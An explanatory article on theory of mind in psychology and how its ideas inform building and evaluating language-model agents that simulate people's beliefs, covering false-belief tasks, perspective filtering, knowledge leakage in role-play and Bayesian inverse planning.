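# Theory of mind in designing and testing language-model agents that simulate human beliefs

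## What theory of mind is and why simulations of people draw on it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. Everyone does this constantly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of someone watching a woman search through her purse. The onlooker can't see what she wants or thinks, but supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in the purse. Psychologists have studied how children develop this ability for more than forty years. Their work is now also read by people who build agents out of large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Some of these builders want an agent that answers or acts as a particular person would, and they look to psychology for ideas about what to build into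 it. Others want tests of whether an agent keeps track of what the people around it know, believe and want.

The standard definition of theory of mind comes from Premack and Woodruff's (1978) research on a chimpanzee. An individual has a theory of mind, they wrote, if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe these states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can predict what others will do. Their chimpanzee, Sarah, watched videotapes of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach, and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. They explained her choices by proposing that she took the person to want the bananas and to know how to get them.

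They also considered explanations that gave Sarah less credit. She might only have completed a familiar sequence of events, or she might have picked what she would do herself in that cage, which they called the empathy view. To test the empathy view, they changed the actor. When the tapes showed Sarah's favourite trainer, she chose the good outcome eight times out of eight. When they showed a man she seemed not to like, she chose it twice out of eight and otherwise picked mishaps, such as the man falling over his box. If she had merely put herself in the actor's place, she would have had no reason to treat the two men differently. Still, the result may show only what Sarah wanted to happen to each man, and it doesn't show that she credited them with different knowledge.

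### The Sally-Anne task

Knowledge and belief are harder to test than wishes, and psychologists settled on a test that uses a short story with two dolls. Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the chocolate to a box. Children are then asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back. Four-year-olds tend to answer correctly that she will look in the basket, while younger children tend to say the box, where the chocolate really is. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner designed the first task of this kind in 1983, and Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it into the Sally and Anne version two years later.

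The test depends on Sally's belief being false. If Anne had left the chocolate in the basket, a child could predict that Sally would look there either by working out what Sally believes or by knowing where the chocolate is and expecting people to go to it. The answer "basket" would not show which the child had done. Once Anne moves the chocolate to the box, a child who reasons from the facts says "box", and only a child who reasons from Sally's belief has grounds to say "basket". The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others made this point in reply to Premack and Woodruff, as Bloom and German (2000) recount in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Experimenters often run a control story in which Sally watches the move, and three-year-olds typically pass that one while failing the original.

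Bloom and German argue that the false-belief task should be abandoned as a test of theory of mind. Their first reason is that passing it takes much more than theory of mind. The child must follow two characters, remember two locations and avoid answering with the object's real location. Three-year-olds also fail a task that involves no beliefs, in which someone photographs a scene, changes the scene and asks what the photograph shows. Older autistic children pass the photograph task but fail Sally-Anne. So children can give the same wrong answer about Sally for different reasons, and a tester cannot identify the reason from the score alone.

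The other complaint is that theory of mind involves more than understanding false beliefs. In one experiment that Bloom and German describe, two-year-olds who wanted a toy from a high shelf were more likely to name it and point to it if their parent had been out of the room when someone put it there. These children would fail the Sally-Anne task, yet they adjusted what they communicated according to what the parent had seen. Bloom and German still consider the task useful because we can learn a good deal about a child or an animal from a pass, though perhaps little from a failure. Leading language models now pass the standard version too, but researchers disagree about what that shows.

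Later work studies theory of mind through a range of tasks. Preschool children in North America and Europe come to understand, in this order, that two people can want different things, that they can believe different things, that someone can be ignorant of a fact, that someone can believe something false, and that a person can feel one way and show another. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that children in China, Japan and Singapore understand ignorance before differing beliefs, and links this to Chinese parents' emphasis on knowing and American parents' emphasis on thinking. The distinction between ignorance and false belief matters when simulating people, because a person who has never heard of a tax should say so or guess, whereas a person with a false belief about it will answer confidently and wrongly.

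Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. "Sally thinks the chocolate is in the basket" attributes a first-order belief, one about the world. If Sally peeks through the window and sees the chocolate being moved, but Anne doesn't notice her, Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is still in the basket. This is a second-order belief, a belief about what someone else believes, and it is false even though Sally's own belief is true. Children pass tests of second-order belief about two years after first-order ones. Beliefs can be nested further, but Premack and Woodruff, whose own example was "Mary knows that John thinks he will win", put the human limit at about four steps.

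### Two accounts of how people do it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes theory-theory, a classic account of how people infer what others want and think. It holds that people understand minds through a theory of hidden causes, much as scientists use theories of atoms and gravity. People apply the theory's general principles without being able to recite them. One principle is roughly that if someone wants an outcome and believes that an action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, they will decide to take that action. Someone who knows that a friend wants a newspaper and that the friend believes the corner shop sells them can use this principle to predict that the friend will walk to the shop. Adherents disagree about whether children build these principles from evidence or are born with the core of them.

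The rival answer, simulation theory, holds that people use their own minds to simulate other people's, so they don't need a store of principles about how minds work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes a chess player who wants to predict her opponent's move. She imagines having the opponent's position and aims, decides what move she would make without making it, and attributes that decision to the opponent. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two accounts to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can calculate its behaviour from its specifications and aerodynamics, or build a model and observe it. People who simulate others don't have to build a model, because their own minds serve as one.

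Defenders of simulation theory say that people attribute their own mental states to others by default and adjust only when they notice a relevant difference. For example, someone who thinks one candidate is obviously better might first guess that an acquaintance will vote for that candidate, then change the guess after considering things the acquaintance has said, or how they dress and eat. This adjustment takes effort because the simulator has to hold back their own preferences while simulating the other person's. The theory therefore predicts that people will often make the mistake of egocentric projection, which means attributing to someone else the preferences or beliefs they would have in that person's place.

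Dennett doubted that the two accounts are distinct. He argued that if he imagines being a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on what he knows about physics. Imagining being another person should likewise require knowledge of that person, and that knowledge looks a lot like a theory. Premack and Woodruff had similarly remarked in a footnote that one must know what a three-year-old knows before one can behave like a three-year-old, and that empathy is then hard to tell apart from theory of mind.

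Each account suggests a way to build a machine. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, equates the form of theory-theory in which the structure is innate with choosing a class of cognitive models. His example is the belief-desire-intention model, in which a program keeps explicit records of what an agent believes, what it wants and what it has committed itself to doing. The designer can then look up why the agent acted, or change one belief and watch the effect, but someone has to fill in the records and write the rules that connect them. Simulation theory suggests a way to start with less work. One of Cuzzolin's principles is that a machine with no evidence about another agent should use its own thinking process to simulate that agent.

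Using one's own mind as a starting point for predicting someone else's depends on an assumption that Cuzzolin spells out, that everyone's mind works in a similar way. This is reasonable for two human chess players but much less safe for a language model simulating a retired bus driver, because the model has absorbed more text than any person could read and has never driven a bus. A model that relies on its own knowledge and adjusts too little for the person it is simulating makes the same error that simulation theory predicts for people.

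### How a language model stands in for a person

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent of this kind into two parts, the language model and a "harness", which is ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, processes its answers and keeps track of state. Builders have three basic ways to make an agent behave like a particular person, and they often combine them.

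The simplest method is a persona prompt, which describes a person and instructs the model to answer as that person. It might read, "You are a 61-year-old woman who owns a bakery in a small town. You left school at sixteen, and you usually vote in local elections." A question follows, and the model continues the text. The description makes some continuations more likely than others, and the model fills in whatever the description leaves out from patterns in its training text. A persona prompt in effect turns the footnote about the three-year-old into an instruction. It tells the model to behave as someone else but leaves open whether the model has worked out what that person knows.

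Builders can also give the agent a memory. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the harness records what has happened to the simulated person. Before each reply, it selects the entries that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. The baker can then recall on Thursday what a customer told her on Monday. If the harness stores only events she witnessed, she can also remain unaware of things nobody told her.

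The third way changes the model itself. Builders collect what real people said or chose, such as survey answers, and train the model further until it gives those responses a higher probability. This can bring the model closer to how a group of people answers, but it does not by itself supply a reason for any answer.

That gap is the main reason to use theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff thought that people predict one another in familiar situations by association, from what usually follows what, and need a theory when the situation is new. Training on past responses is well suited to questions that resemble past questions. Cuzzolin likewise thinks a machine theory of mind is promising for rare cases, because people have rich mental lives that show only partly in what they do. He also calls it an open question how a theory learned from observation could make up for missing observations. Modelling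 minds inside a simulation may therefore help, but it has to be shown to improve on plain training on human data.

### Simulated persons and partner models

The agent described so far answers questions alone. In many simulations, it interacts with others and has two tasks that are easy to confuse.

Say the baker is called Joan, and her town is about to vote on closing the high street to cars. She plans to vote against it because she believes most of her customers drive. A council survey found most of them walk, but she has not read it. Her neighbour Pete tells her that closing the street will bring her more trade.

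A simulated person is an agent meant to answer or act as a particular person would. To reply as Joan, the agent must ignore the survey, hold her mistaken belief about her customers and care about the bakery as she does. Her reply also depends on what she thinks of Pete. She may ask him for figures if she thinks he has seen some, but she will give the same sentence from him little weight if she thinks he mainly wants quiet under his bedroom window. She may also suspect that he thinks her mind is closed, which is a second-order belief, and soften her tone to prove him wrong. The agent therefore needs a partner model, a representation of what the other party in an interaction knows, believes and wants.

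The partner model here consists of Joan's beliefs about Pete, which can be as mistaken as her idea of who drives to the shop. A designer who also simulates Pete will have a record of his true motives. Copying them into Joan's prompt would make her better informed about Pete than a neighbour could be, so the simulation would no longer represent Joan accurately.

Simulating a person and modelling a partner are separate jobs, and an agent may do only one of them. An agent that answers an opinion survey as Joan needs no partner model. A tutoring program needs one to work out what a pupil has misunderstood, but it doesn't simulate anyone. Van Duijn and colleagues divide agents by use into those that assist people and those that interact with one another, whether on tasks or in simulations of human behaviour. Both kinds include agents with partner models, and a simulated person in conversation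 nearly always needs one.

Simulating Joan's two minutes on the pavement requires every part of a simulated mind. The agent needs a limit on what she could know, or her answers will reflect the survey. It also needs her beliefs and wants. She has probably never written these down, so the designer must infer them from what she has said and done, for example by asking which beliefs and wants would make her actions sensible. The agent needs her values too, because they decide whether she would give up some of her takings for a street where children can walk safely. It must also record how her beliefs depend on each other and how they change. If Pete convinces her that her customers walk, her objection to the closure should weaken, because it rested on how they travel, but her low opinion of the council should not change. Finally, the agent has to produce words and choices, which may not agree.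 Joan may tell Pete that he is talking nonsense and still vote for the closure on Thursday.

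## Limiting a simulated person to what that person could know

Joan the baker has not read the survey that found most of her customers walk. Suppose an official had read the results aloud at a public meeting. Joan might have stayed at home, stood too far back to hear, or heard the phrase "active travel mode share" and not known what it meant. In each case she would still think her customers drive, because she would have learned nothing that could change her mind. She might also have followed every word but decided that the council made the numbers up, in which case she would know what the survey found without believing it.

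### From perception to belief

*Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) splits this reasoning into two steps. Perception inference means working out who perceived each event, and perception-to-belief inference means using this to infer what a person believes. In the Sally-Anne story, the first step is to notice that Sally did not see Anne move the chocolate. The second is to conclude that Sally thinks it is still in the basket.

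Jung and colleagues tested the steps separately on eight language models available in early 2024. They used two existing tests, one made of short stories about objects moved between containers and the other of written conversations that some speakers leave and rejoin. For every sentence or utterance, they recorded who had perceived it. The models were good at the first step, naming the right perceivers for an average of 78% of the sentences in the stories and 93% of the utterances in the conversations.

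The models did poorly on the second step even when Jung and colleagues gave them the correct list of perceivers. GPT-4 Turbo answered 72% of the false-belief questions about the stories correctly, and Llama-3 70B answered 32%. When the researchers then deleted everything the character had not perceived, the models scored 99% and 98%. So they had the information they needed but could not disregard the rest. Psychologists call the ability to suppress irrelevant information inhibitory control, and they consider it important for the development of theory of mind in children.

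Knowing what someone perceived is not enough to tell what they believe, as Joan's doubts about the council show. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, therefore also ask how a person learned of an event and which beliefs it bears on. Opening a cabinet and finding it empty gives someone a reason to think the magazine is elsewhere, which a person who never opened it lacks. Someone who hears that the magazine is in the cabinet has learned only what the speaker said, which may be false.

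Their program keeps a separate store for each person, recording what that person saw, did, said and heard, and the source of each item. In one experiment built from 50 stories, they varied where an object went and whether a character saw the move. When the character had not seen it, adding the stores raised accuracy about the character's belief from 22% to 99%. Accuracy about the object's real location was 100% with or without the stores. Without them, the program usually failed to separate the character's view from the facts, as three-year-olds do in the Sally-Anne task.

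### Filtering by perspective

Perspective filtering means removing from a model's input whatever the person being modelled could not perceive or understand. An early version is SimToM, which Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) presented in *Think Twice*. They took the idea from simulation theory. SimToM uses two separate calls to the model:

1. The first prompt contains the whole story and asks which events a named character knows about.
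2. The second prompt contains only the events listed in the answer, followed by the question about the character.

In one example, a woman fills a cup with whole milk, and a man swaps it for oat milk while she isn't looking. She then serves the drink. A model given the whole story often answers that she thinks she served oat milk. With SimToM, the first call should leave out the swap, so the second call doesn't mention oat milk.

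On false-belief questions about the container stories, SimToM raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 67% to 81% and GPT-4's from 26% to 88%, although a small Llama 2 model lost four points. When Wilf and colleagues combined the two calls into one prompt, so that the model still had the full story in its input while it answered, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 59%, which is worse than with no filtering. When they paid people to write the filtered stories, GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 96%, so most of its remaining errors with SimToM came from poor filtering.

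Jung and colleagues object that SimToM's prompts contain hints tailored to the test, such as lists of the kinds of events a character should be aware of. Their method, PercepToM, asks the model only to name who perceived each sentence, and ordinary code then deletes the sentences that the character missed. On the conversations, they gave credit only when a model correctly answered five kinds of question about the same piece of information. By this measure, GPT-4o's score rose from 2% to 57% in the false-belief cases. The gains were uneven, and Llama-3 70B's score fell from 80% to 74% on the false-belief stories.

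Both methods can only remove information. This works for a story whose narrator mentions everything relevant, but real people believe many things that no narrator has written down. When Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on 30 questions about everyday situations, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to fill in the person's view. It sensibly guessed that someone who had not replied to a message was busy with schoolwork, but in another case it made up the whole premise.

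### A memory for each character

In a long simulation, builders can filter events once, as they enter memory, instead of filtering the whole history before every reply. *Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for characters from novels. Its system, ReverieMem, gives each character first-person summaries of the scenes in which that character was present. It also stores facts from the book, each with a list of the characters who could know it. A character is on the list if they took part in the event, witnessed it, or belong to an organisation in which the fact is public, or if everyone in that world knows it. Before a character speaks, the system recalls relevant scenes and then searches only the facts that character could know.

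Tang and colleagues wrote 4,386 multiple-choice questions about eight novels. In 1,944 of them, the correct choice was to decline, because the character could not have known the answer. Inspector Lestrade, for instance, should not confirm a deduction that Sherlock Holmes made in his absence. An agent that searched a shared memory of the whole book answered 64% of the answerable questions correctly but declined only 10% of those it should have declined. ReverieMem, which limits who can retrieve each fact, answered 68% correctly and declined 81%. The researchers combined the two scores in a weighted harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. ReverieMem scored 73.3 on this measure, and the next-best system scored 38.7. When they kept all the facts but removed the limit on retrieval, ReverieMem's score fell to 52.6.

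These numbers show that the agent mostly kept to its access lists. They are weaker evidence that the lists are right, because the same judgements about who could know a fact also determined which answers counted as correct. The agent still answered about a fifth of the questions it should have declined, possibly because the model was trained on text about Sherlock Holmes. Filtering its input can't remove what it learned there. Similarly, a builder can keep the survey out of Joan's prompt, but the model may still draw on what it learned in training about how shoppers travel.

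### One writer for every part

Builders can avoid this bookkeeping by asking one model to write the whole conversation between Joan and Pete. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, tested how this affects a simulation. They gave pairs of characters private goals and secrets and simulated their meetings in three ways. In the first, a single model had both characters' information and wrote both sides. In the second, two agents took turns, each given only its own character's information. The third also used two agents but gave each the other's goals and secrets as well. For each of the three setups, they ran 450 conversations with GPT-3.5 and 450 with Mixtral-8x7B, and had GPT-4 rate how far the characters achieved their goals.

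Characters did much better when one model wrote both parts than when a separate agent played each, because the single model knew what both characters knew. In one scenario, two strangers at a party each have a list of friends and want to find out whether they have a friend in common. The single model, which had both lists, first mentioned the right name 13% of the way through the conversation on average, as if by a lucky guess, while the separate agents took until 39%. In a bargaining scenario, the single model reached a deal in 94% of conversations and the separate agents in 30%.

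Hidden information explains only part of the single writer's advantage. Agents that could see each other's secrets did about as well as the single writer at finding the mutual friend but significantly worse at bargaining. The single writer apparently also steered both characters towards agreement. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 further on such scripts and then ran it as separate agents again. It had learned to be agreeable and closed 93% of its deals, but it hardly improved at finding mutual friends.

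The scripts are easy to mistake for good simulations because human raters found them more natural than the conversations between separate agents. Someone who used them to study the dispute over the high street might conclude that neighbours usually reach a compromise by talking. Readers of a published simulation may not know which method produced it. Zhou and colleagues had to search the code of *Generative Agents*, a 2023 simulation by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, to discover that its first version wrote social interactions with a single model that could see every character's information. The models in Zhou and colleagues' experiments are now old, but a better model that is given both characters' lists of friends still has no need to make the characters ask each other about them.

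### The curse of knowledge in role-playing models

Using one agent per character doesn't limit what each character knows if every agent receives the full record of the scene. Games and simulations often give the model a description of everything that happened, with notes on who could see or hear it, and rely on the model to follow the notes. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models do so. The curse of knowledge is psychologists' term for the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when reasoning about someone who knows less.

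Zhang wrote 480 short scenes, each of which hides one fact about an object and a place from the character. Every scene has a twin that differs only in this fact. In one version, the character fails to hear that the glove is in the church, and in the other, that the broom is in the stairwell. A reply uses the target if it names the object or place from its own version, and the foil if it names one from the twin. The measure, called net use, is

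D = I(target) − I(foil),

where I is 1 if the reply contains such a mention and 0 if it doesn't. Zhang averages D over the replies and reports it in percentage points. A model that always suggests looking in the church will score a hit in one version and a false hit in the other, and the two cancel out. Net use reaches 100 points only if every reply gives away its own scene's fact and never the twin's.

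In the first study, a companion asked the character about something that was said nearby. The speech was either in a language missing from the character's list of languages or in English that the record marked as inaudible to the character. Eleven open-weight models had a net use of 67 points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72 points for speech it couldn't hear. Net use was still 50 points when the companion only asked what to do next.

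Most of the models had read the notes correctly. Zhang asked them separately, outside the role-play, whether the character could hear and understand the speech. For the foreign-language scenes, ten of the eleven were right at least 87% of the time. In the scenes they judged correctly, net use was still 68 points. For unheard speech, nine models did as well, but two often misread the note. One character said it could not understand the speech and then reported its topic: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

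A second study extended the test to actions the character couldn't see and private messages it couldn't read, with net use of 61 and 72 points. The hidden facts also affected what characters did. When four models had to choose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact from one place to the other made them 49 to 63 points more likely to choose the matching place. In the Sally-Anne test, the equivalent mistake would be for a model playing Sally to search where Anne moved the marble while Sally was away.

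Zhang also ran six proprietary models on the main conditions of the first study. Five rarely leaked. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 scored at most 1 point, Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9. These five still passed on about 99% of what their characters were allowed to know, so they weren't simply refusing to talk. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked more, with 26 points when the record listed only the character's languages, but that fell to 3 when Zhang let it reason for longer before replying. Longer reasoning barely helped most of the open-weight models.

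Whether a model avoided using speech its character had not heard could depend on prompt details that should make no difference. In one format of the second study, Gemma-4-31B never leaked unheard speech. When Zhang changed only the layout of the scene record, its net use of that speech rose to 62 points, and on a fresh set of scenes it rose from 0 to 96. For Qwen3.8-27B, the description of the character mattered instead. Changing four such details at once raised net use from 0 to 21 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 in Claude Sonnet 5.5, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1. Builders therefore need to retest an agent after rearranging its prompt.

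Zhang suggests that the habit comes from fiction, where writers often translate foreign speech for the reader and report what the characters failed to notice. A further experiment fits this explanation: models leaked almost as much when they wrote the character's line as the author of the scene (76 and 81 points in the two main conditions) as when they were told to be the character (82 and 87 points on the same question). So a model playing one part may be writing much as Zhou and colleagues' single author did, even though it produces only one side of the conversation.

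### Who should do the filtering

Zhang compared several remedies, including a list-first prompt, which makes the model list what the character can perceive and understand, then answer from that list. In the first study, this prompt cut net use by 64.7% and barely reduced the use of permitted information. Its success depended on whether the model kept the hidden fact out of the list. Some models did so and then leaked almost nothing, but GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden fact in 91% of its lists in cases where the character couldn't understand the speech.

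Another remedy, self-filtering, has the model prepare its own filtered version of the scene. In the third, which Zhang calls a character view, the harness filters the scene instead. It reads the access notes, keeps the events the character perceived and replaces the others with whatever the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." The table gives results for six open-weight models in the second study. The first number in each cell is net use in points, which should be low. The second is the percentage of replies that use the same information when the character is allowed to have it, which should be high.

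| What the model receives | Unheard speech | Foreign speech | Unseen action | Private message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene with access notes | 57 / 90 | 31 / 92 | 46 / 79 | 57 / 94 |
| The same, plus a written rule | 34 / 93 | 32 / 96 | 27 / 97 | 31 / 97 |
| Scene filtered by the model itself | 48 / 94 | 2 / 63 | 22 / 82 | 5 / 53 |
| Character view built by the harness | 0 / 89 | 0 / 88 | 0 / 81 | 0 / 91 |

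Self-filtering stopped most leaks of foreign speech and private messages, but it also removed much of what the character should have known. For example, Qwen3.8-27B reduced a remark to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character spoke Japanese. Across all eleven open-weight models, the character view lowered net use from 60.7 points to zero.

The zero is expected, since a model can hardly reveal a fact that it never received and couldn't have learned in training. The more informative result is that permitted use did not fall over the eleven models. The replacement sentences also helped. In a test of four models, characters mentioned the part of a hidden event they could have observed in 100% of replies under the character view, but in only 32% when Zhang deleted hidden events altogether. Joan, for example, may not know what Pete whispered to the councillor, but she could have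 seen him whisper and may draw conclusions from that.

The scenes are short, come from templates and contain one hidden fact each, so it is unclear how well any of these remedies would work in a long story with many characters. The character view also depends on correct access notes. A game has such notes because its programmers decide who can hear what. No such record exists for a real baker, so a designer must estimate what she has read, heard and forgotten. If the designer wrongly assumes that she read the survey, the filter will let the survey through every time.

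### The curse of knowledge in people

Adults almost always pass the ordinary Sally-Anne task, so psychologists need finer measures to detect the curse of knowledge in them. *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (Birch and Bloom, 2007) used a story about a girl called Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister moves it to another container and rearranges all the containers so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants then estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. Although Vicki's own knowledge was the same in both cases, participants who knew that the violin was in the red container gave it 34% on average, while those who knew only that the violin had moved gave it 23%.

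Later work suggests that the effect is real but perhaps smaller than first reported. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment seven times with larger samples. Their combined estimate was 0.20 standard deviations, less than half of the original 0.47. Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults’ egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, wondered whether some participants had seen Vicki as an outsider and so projected less of their own knowledge onto her. In three experiments with about 1,300 people, they found the curse of knowledge again, but it was no weaker when the protagonist was from another ethnic group or was a dog.

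Adults make more obvious mistakes when they have to act on someone else's view. In the director task, which Boaz Keysar and colleagues popularized, a "director" tells a participant which objects to move but can't see all the objects the participant sees. If the director asks for the small candle, and the smallest candle is hidden from the director, the participant should take the next smallest. Participants often reach for the hidden one. Keysar's team tried to make the director's ignorance impossible to overlook, for instance by having participants hide the object in a bag themselves. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* reports that none of these changes improved participants' performance.

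*Perspective-taking across cultures* describes such adults as working out what their partner can see and then failing to use it, much as Zhang's models do. Researchers disagree about how deep-seated this bias is in people. According to *Adolescents are delayed at inferring complex social intentions in others*, studies of adults with the director task are strong evidence against the idea that people start from their own view by default. In the rival account, several sources of information compete, and the wording of the instruction can determine which one prevails.

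If people have this bias, a faithful simulation should arguably have some of it too. But Zhang's characters make a different kind of error. Participants in the violin experiment overestimated what Vicki would do because of something they knew. A character who repeats a conversation it couldn't hear is using information available only to the model. No real person can make that mistake, so a builder has no reason to preserve it.

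The human bias belongs in Joan's idea of what Pete knows. Joan knows how thin her margins are, and she may assume that Pete has some idea of this and is being callous when he suggests closing the street. An agent that filtered Pete's knowledge perfectly would make her more considerate than most people are. Tang and colleagues leave modeling how characters reason about one another's knowledge to future work. A builder could give the agent only what Joan knows and let it estimate Pete's view from that, without a second filter. This would probably make Joan somewhat egocentric, but not necessarily to the same degree as a real person. The violin story is one way to check. Simulated adults who know where the violin is should rate the red container higher than those who don't, by roughly as much as real participants do.

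## Inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour

A filter that keeps the council survey away from Joan doesn't supply the beliefs she does hold. The designer has to infer those from what she has done, by asking which beliefs and desires would explain it. Researchers call this inverse planning. Several explanations usually fit the same behaviour. For instance, Joan went to one public meeting about the high street and left halfway through. She may have thought the discussion of her street was over, or wanted to be in bed by nine because she is a baker and gets up at four.

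### Running a planner backwards

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared the problem to vision. Computer graphics turns a description of a scene into an image, and vision works back from the image to the scene. Similarly, a planner works out what someone will do from what they believe and want, and an observer works back from what they did. The forward half assumes that people are roughly rational, so they tend to choose actions that get them what they want at little cost, given what they believe. The backward half is Bayes' rule:

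P(b, d | a) ∝ P(a | b, d) P(b) P(d)

Here b is a belief, d is a desire, and a is the observed action. P(b) and P(d) are the priors, the probabilities of the belief and the desire before the action is observed. P(a | b, d) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that belief and desire would act this way. Multiplying the three for every combination of belief and desire, then scaling the results so they add up to 1, gives the posterior, P(b, d | a). This version treats beliefs and desires as independent in the prior, which is a simplification because people sometimes believe what they want to be true.

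If the model assumed perfect rationality, one odd step would rule out the true explanation for good. Researchers therefore use a softmax rule, which makes better actions more probable but never certain:

P(a | b, d) = exp(β U(a)) / Σ exp(β U(a′))

U(a) is the value the person expects from action a, minus its cost, and the sum is over all available actions. β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is large they almost always choose the best one.

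In the 2009 work, the observer inferred only goals, because the model assumed that everyone's beliefs matched the facts. Sixteen people watched a dot move through a maze containing three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was whenever the animation paused. They rated two goals about equally while the dot was on the shortest route to both, and became confident in one when the dot took a step that suited only that goal. The version of the model that best matched their ratings allowed the dot to change its goal along the way.

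### A worked example

Suppose someone walks past a box and crosses the room to a basket that they know holds an orange. They haven't looked into the box, but they believe either that it holds an apple or that it holds an orange. The fruit they want is worth 10 to them, and the other is worth 0. Crossing the room lowers their utility by 2, taking the fruit from the box doesn't lower it, and β is 1. Each of the four combinations of belief and desire has a prior probability of 0.25.

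| Wants | Believes the box holds | Value of box | Value of basket | Probability of crossing | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Apple | 0 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.81 |
| Orange | Orange | 10 | 8 | 0.119 | 0.10 |
| Apple | Apple | 10 | −2 | 0.000006 | 0.00 |
| Apple | Orange | 0 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.10 |

In the first row, the basket is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and the box 0, so the softmax rule gives exp(8) / (exp(8) + exp(0)), or 0.9997. The four crossing probabilities add up to 1.238. Because the priors are equal, dividing each probability by this total gives the posterior. Summing the posteriors for the rows where the person wants an orange gives a probability of about 0.90, and summing those for the rows where they believe the box holds an apple gives about 0.81.

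The observer has to infer the belief and the desire together, because the same walk across the room supports opposite conclusions about the belief depending on the desire. Suppose the person later mentions that they wanted an apple. Only the bottom two rows remain possible, and crossing the room is almost 20,000 times more probable in the last row than in the one above it. The observer should now be nearly certain that the person thought the box held an orange and made a small mistake by crossing for another one.

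### How closely the model matches human judgement

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) extended the model to beliefs that may be false, an approach they called Bayesian theory of mind. In their scenarios, a hungry student can buy lunch from a Korean, a Lebanese or a Mexican food truck. The campus has two parking spots, one hidden behind a building. In one scenario, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

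The model reaches the same conclusion. It calculates what the student can see from each position and updates his beliefs to match. It assigns a value to each truck and a small penalty to each step, then computes how probable the whole walk would be for each combination of initial beliefs and values. Walking past the Korean truck makes sense only if he hopes to find a truck he likes more, and turning round shows that the Lebanese truck isn't the one he hoped for.

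Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs. The table gives the correlation between their average ratings and the predictions of four models over 73 scenarios.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

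Removing either false beliefs or the effort of walking made the model useless for predicting how people judged beliefs, and worse at predicting how they judged desires. The movement-cue formula in the last row simply links walking towards a truck with wanting it and expecting it to be there. It matched the belief ratings as well as the full model did, although the researchers had to fit ten weights to the participants' answers. In a second experiment, participants could not see the carts and had to infer where each one stood from the path of someone who could. The full model reached 0.91 and the movement-cue formula 0.61.

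The participants watched a student who was only a triangle on a screen and had no real desires. A high correlation therefore means that the model infers what people would infer. That may be the right target for a partner model, since Joan's picture of Pete should be the one a person would form. But a designer who wants to know what Joan herself believes needs a correct inference, and these experiments can't test whether the model's inferences are correct.

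### What a language model adds

Baker and colleagues had to specify every possible belief, desire and action in advance, along with a map of the campus. Nobody can write such a list for someone deciding how to vote. A language model can do up to three parts of this work: proposing hypotheses about what someone believes or wants, estimating how likely an action is under each hypothesis, and writing the model of the situation from a description.

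LAIP, short for LLM-augmented inverse planning, does the first two. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, describe these steps:

1. The language model proposes hypotheses about a person's preferences, usually 20 of them, and may also set the priors.
2. At each step, it reads what the person can see and do, and estimates how probable each action would be if a given hypothesis were true. Each hypothesis gets a separate call.
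3. Once the person acts, ordinary code applies Bayes' rule, and the posterior becomes the prior for the next step.

In one test, which resembled the food trucks, someone walks to where they can see a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed and goes back to a Chinese one, ignoring an open Mexican restaurant on the way. LAIP with GPT-4o assigned a 48% probability to the right ranking, with Japanese first and Chinese second. GPT-4o alone assigned it 1% when asked directly and 12% when asked to follow all the steps within one answer. Some of the other prompting methods tested raised the probability that the person preferred Chinese food, because the person ended up eating it.

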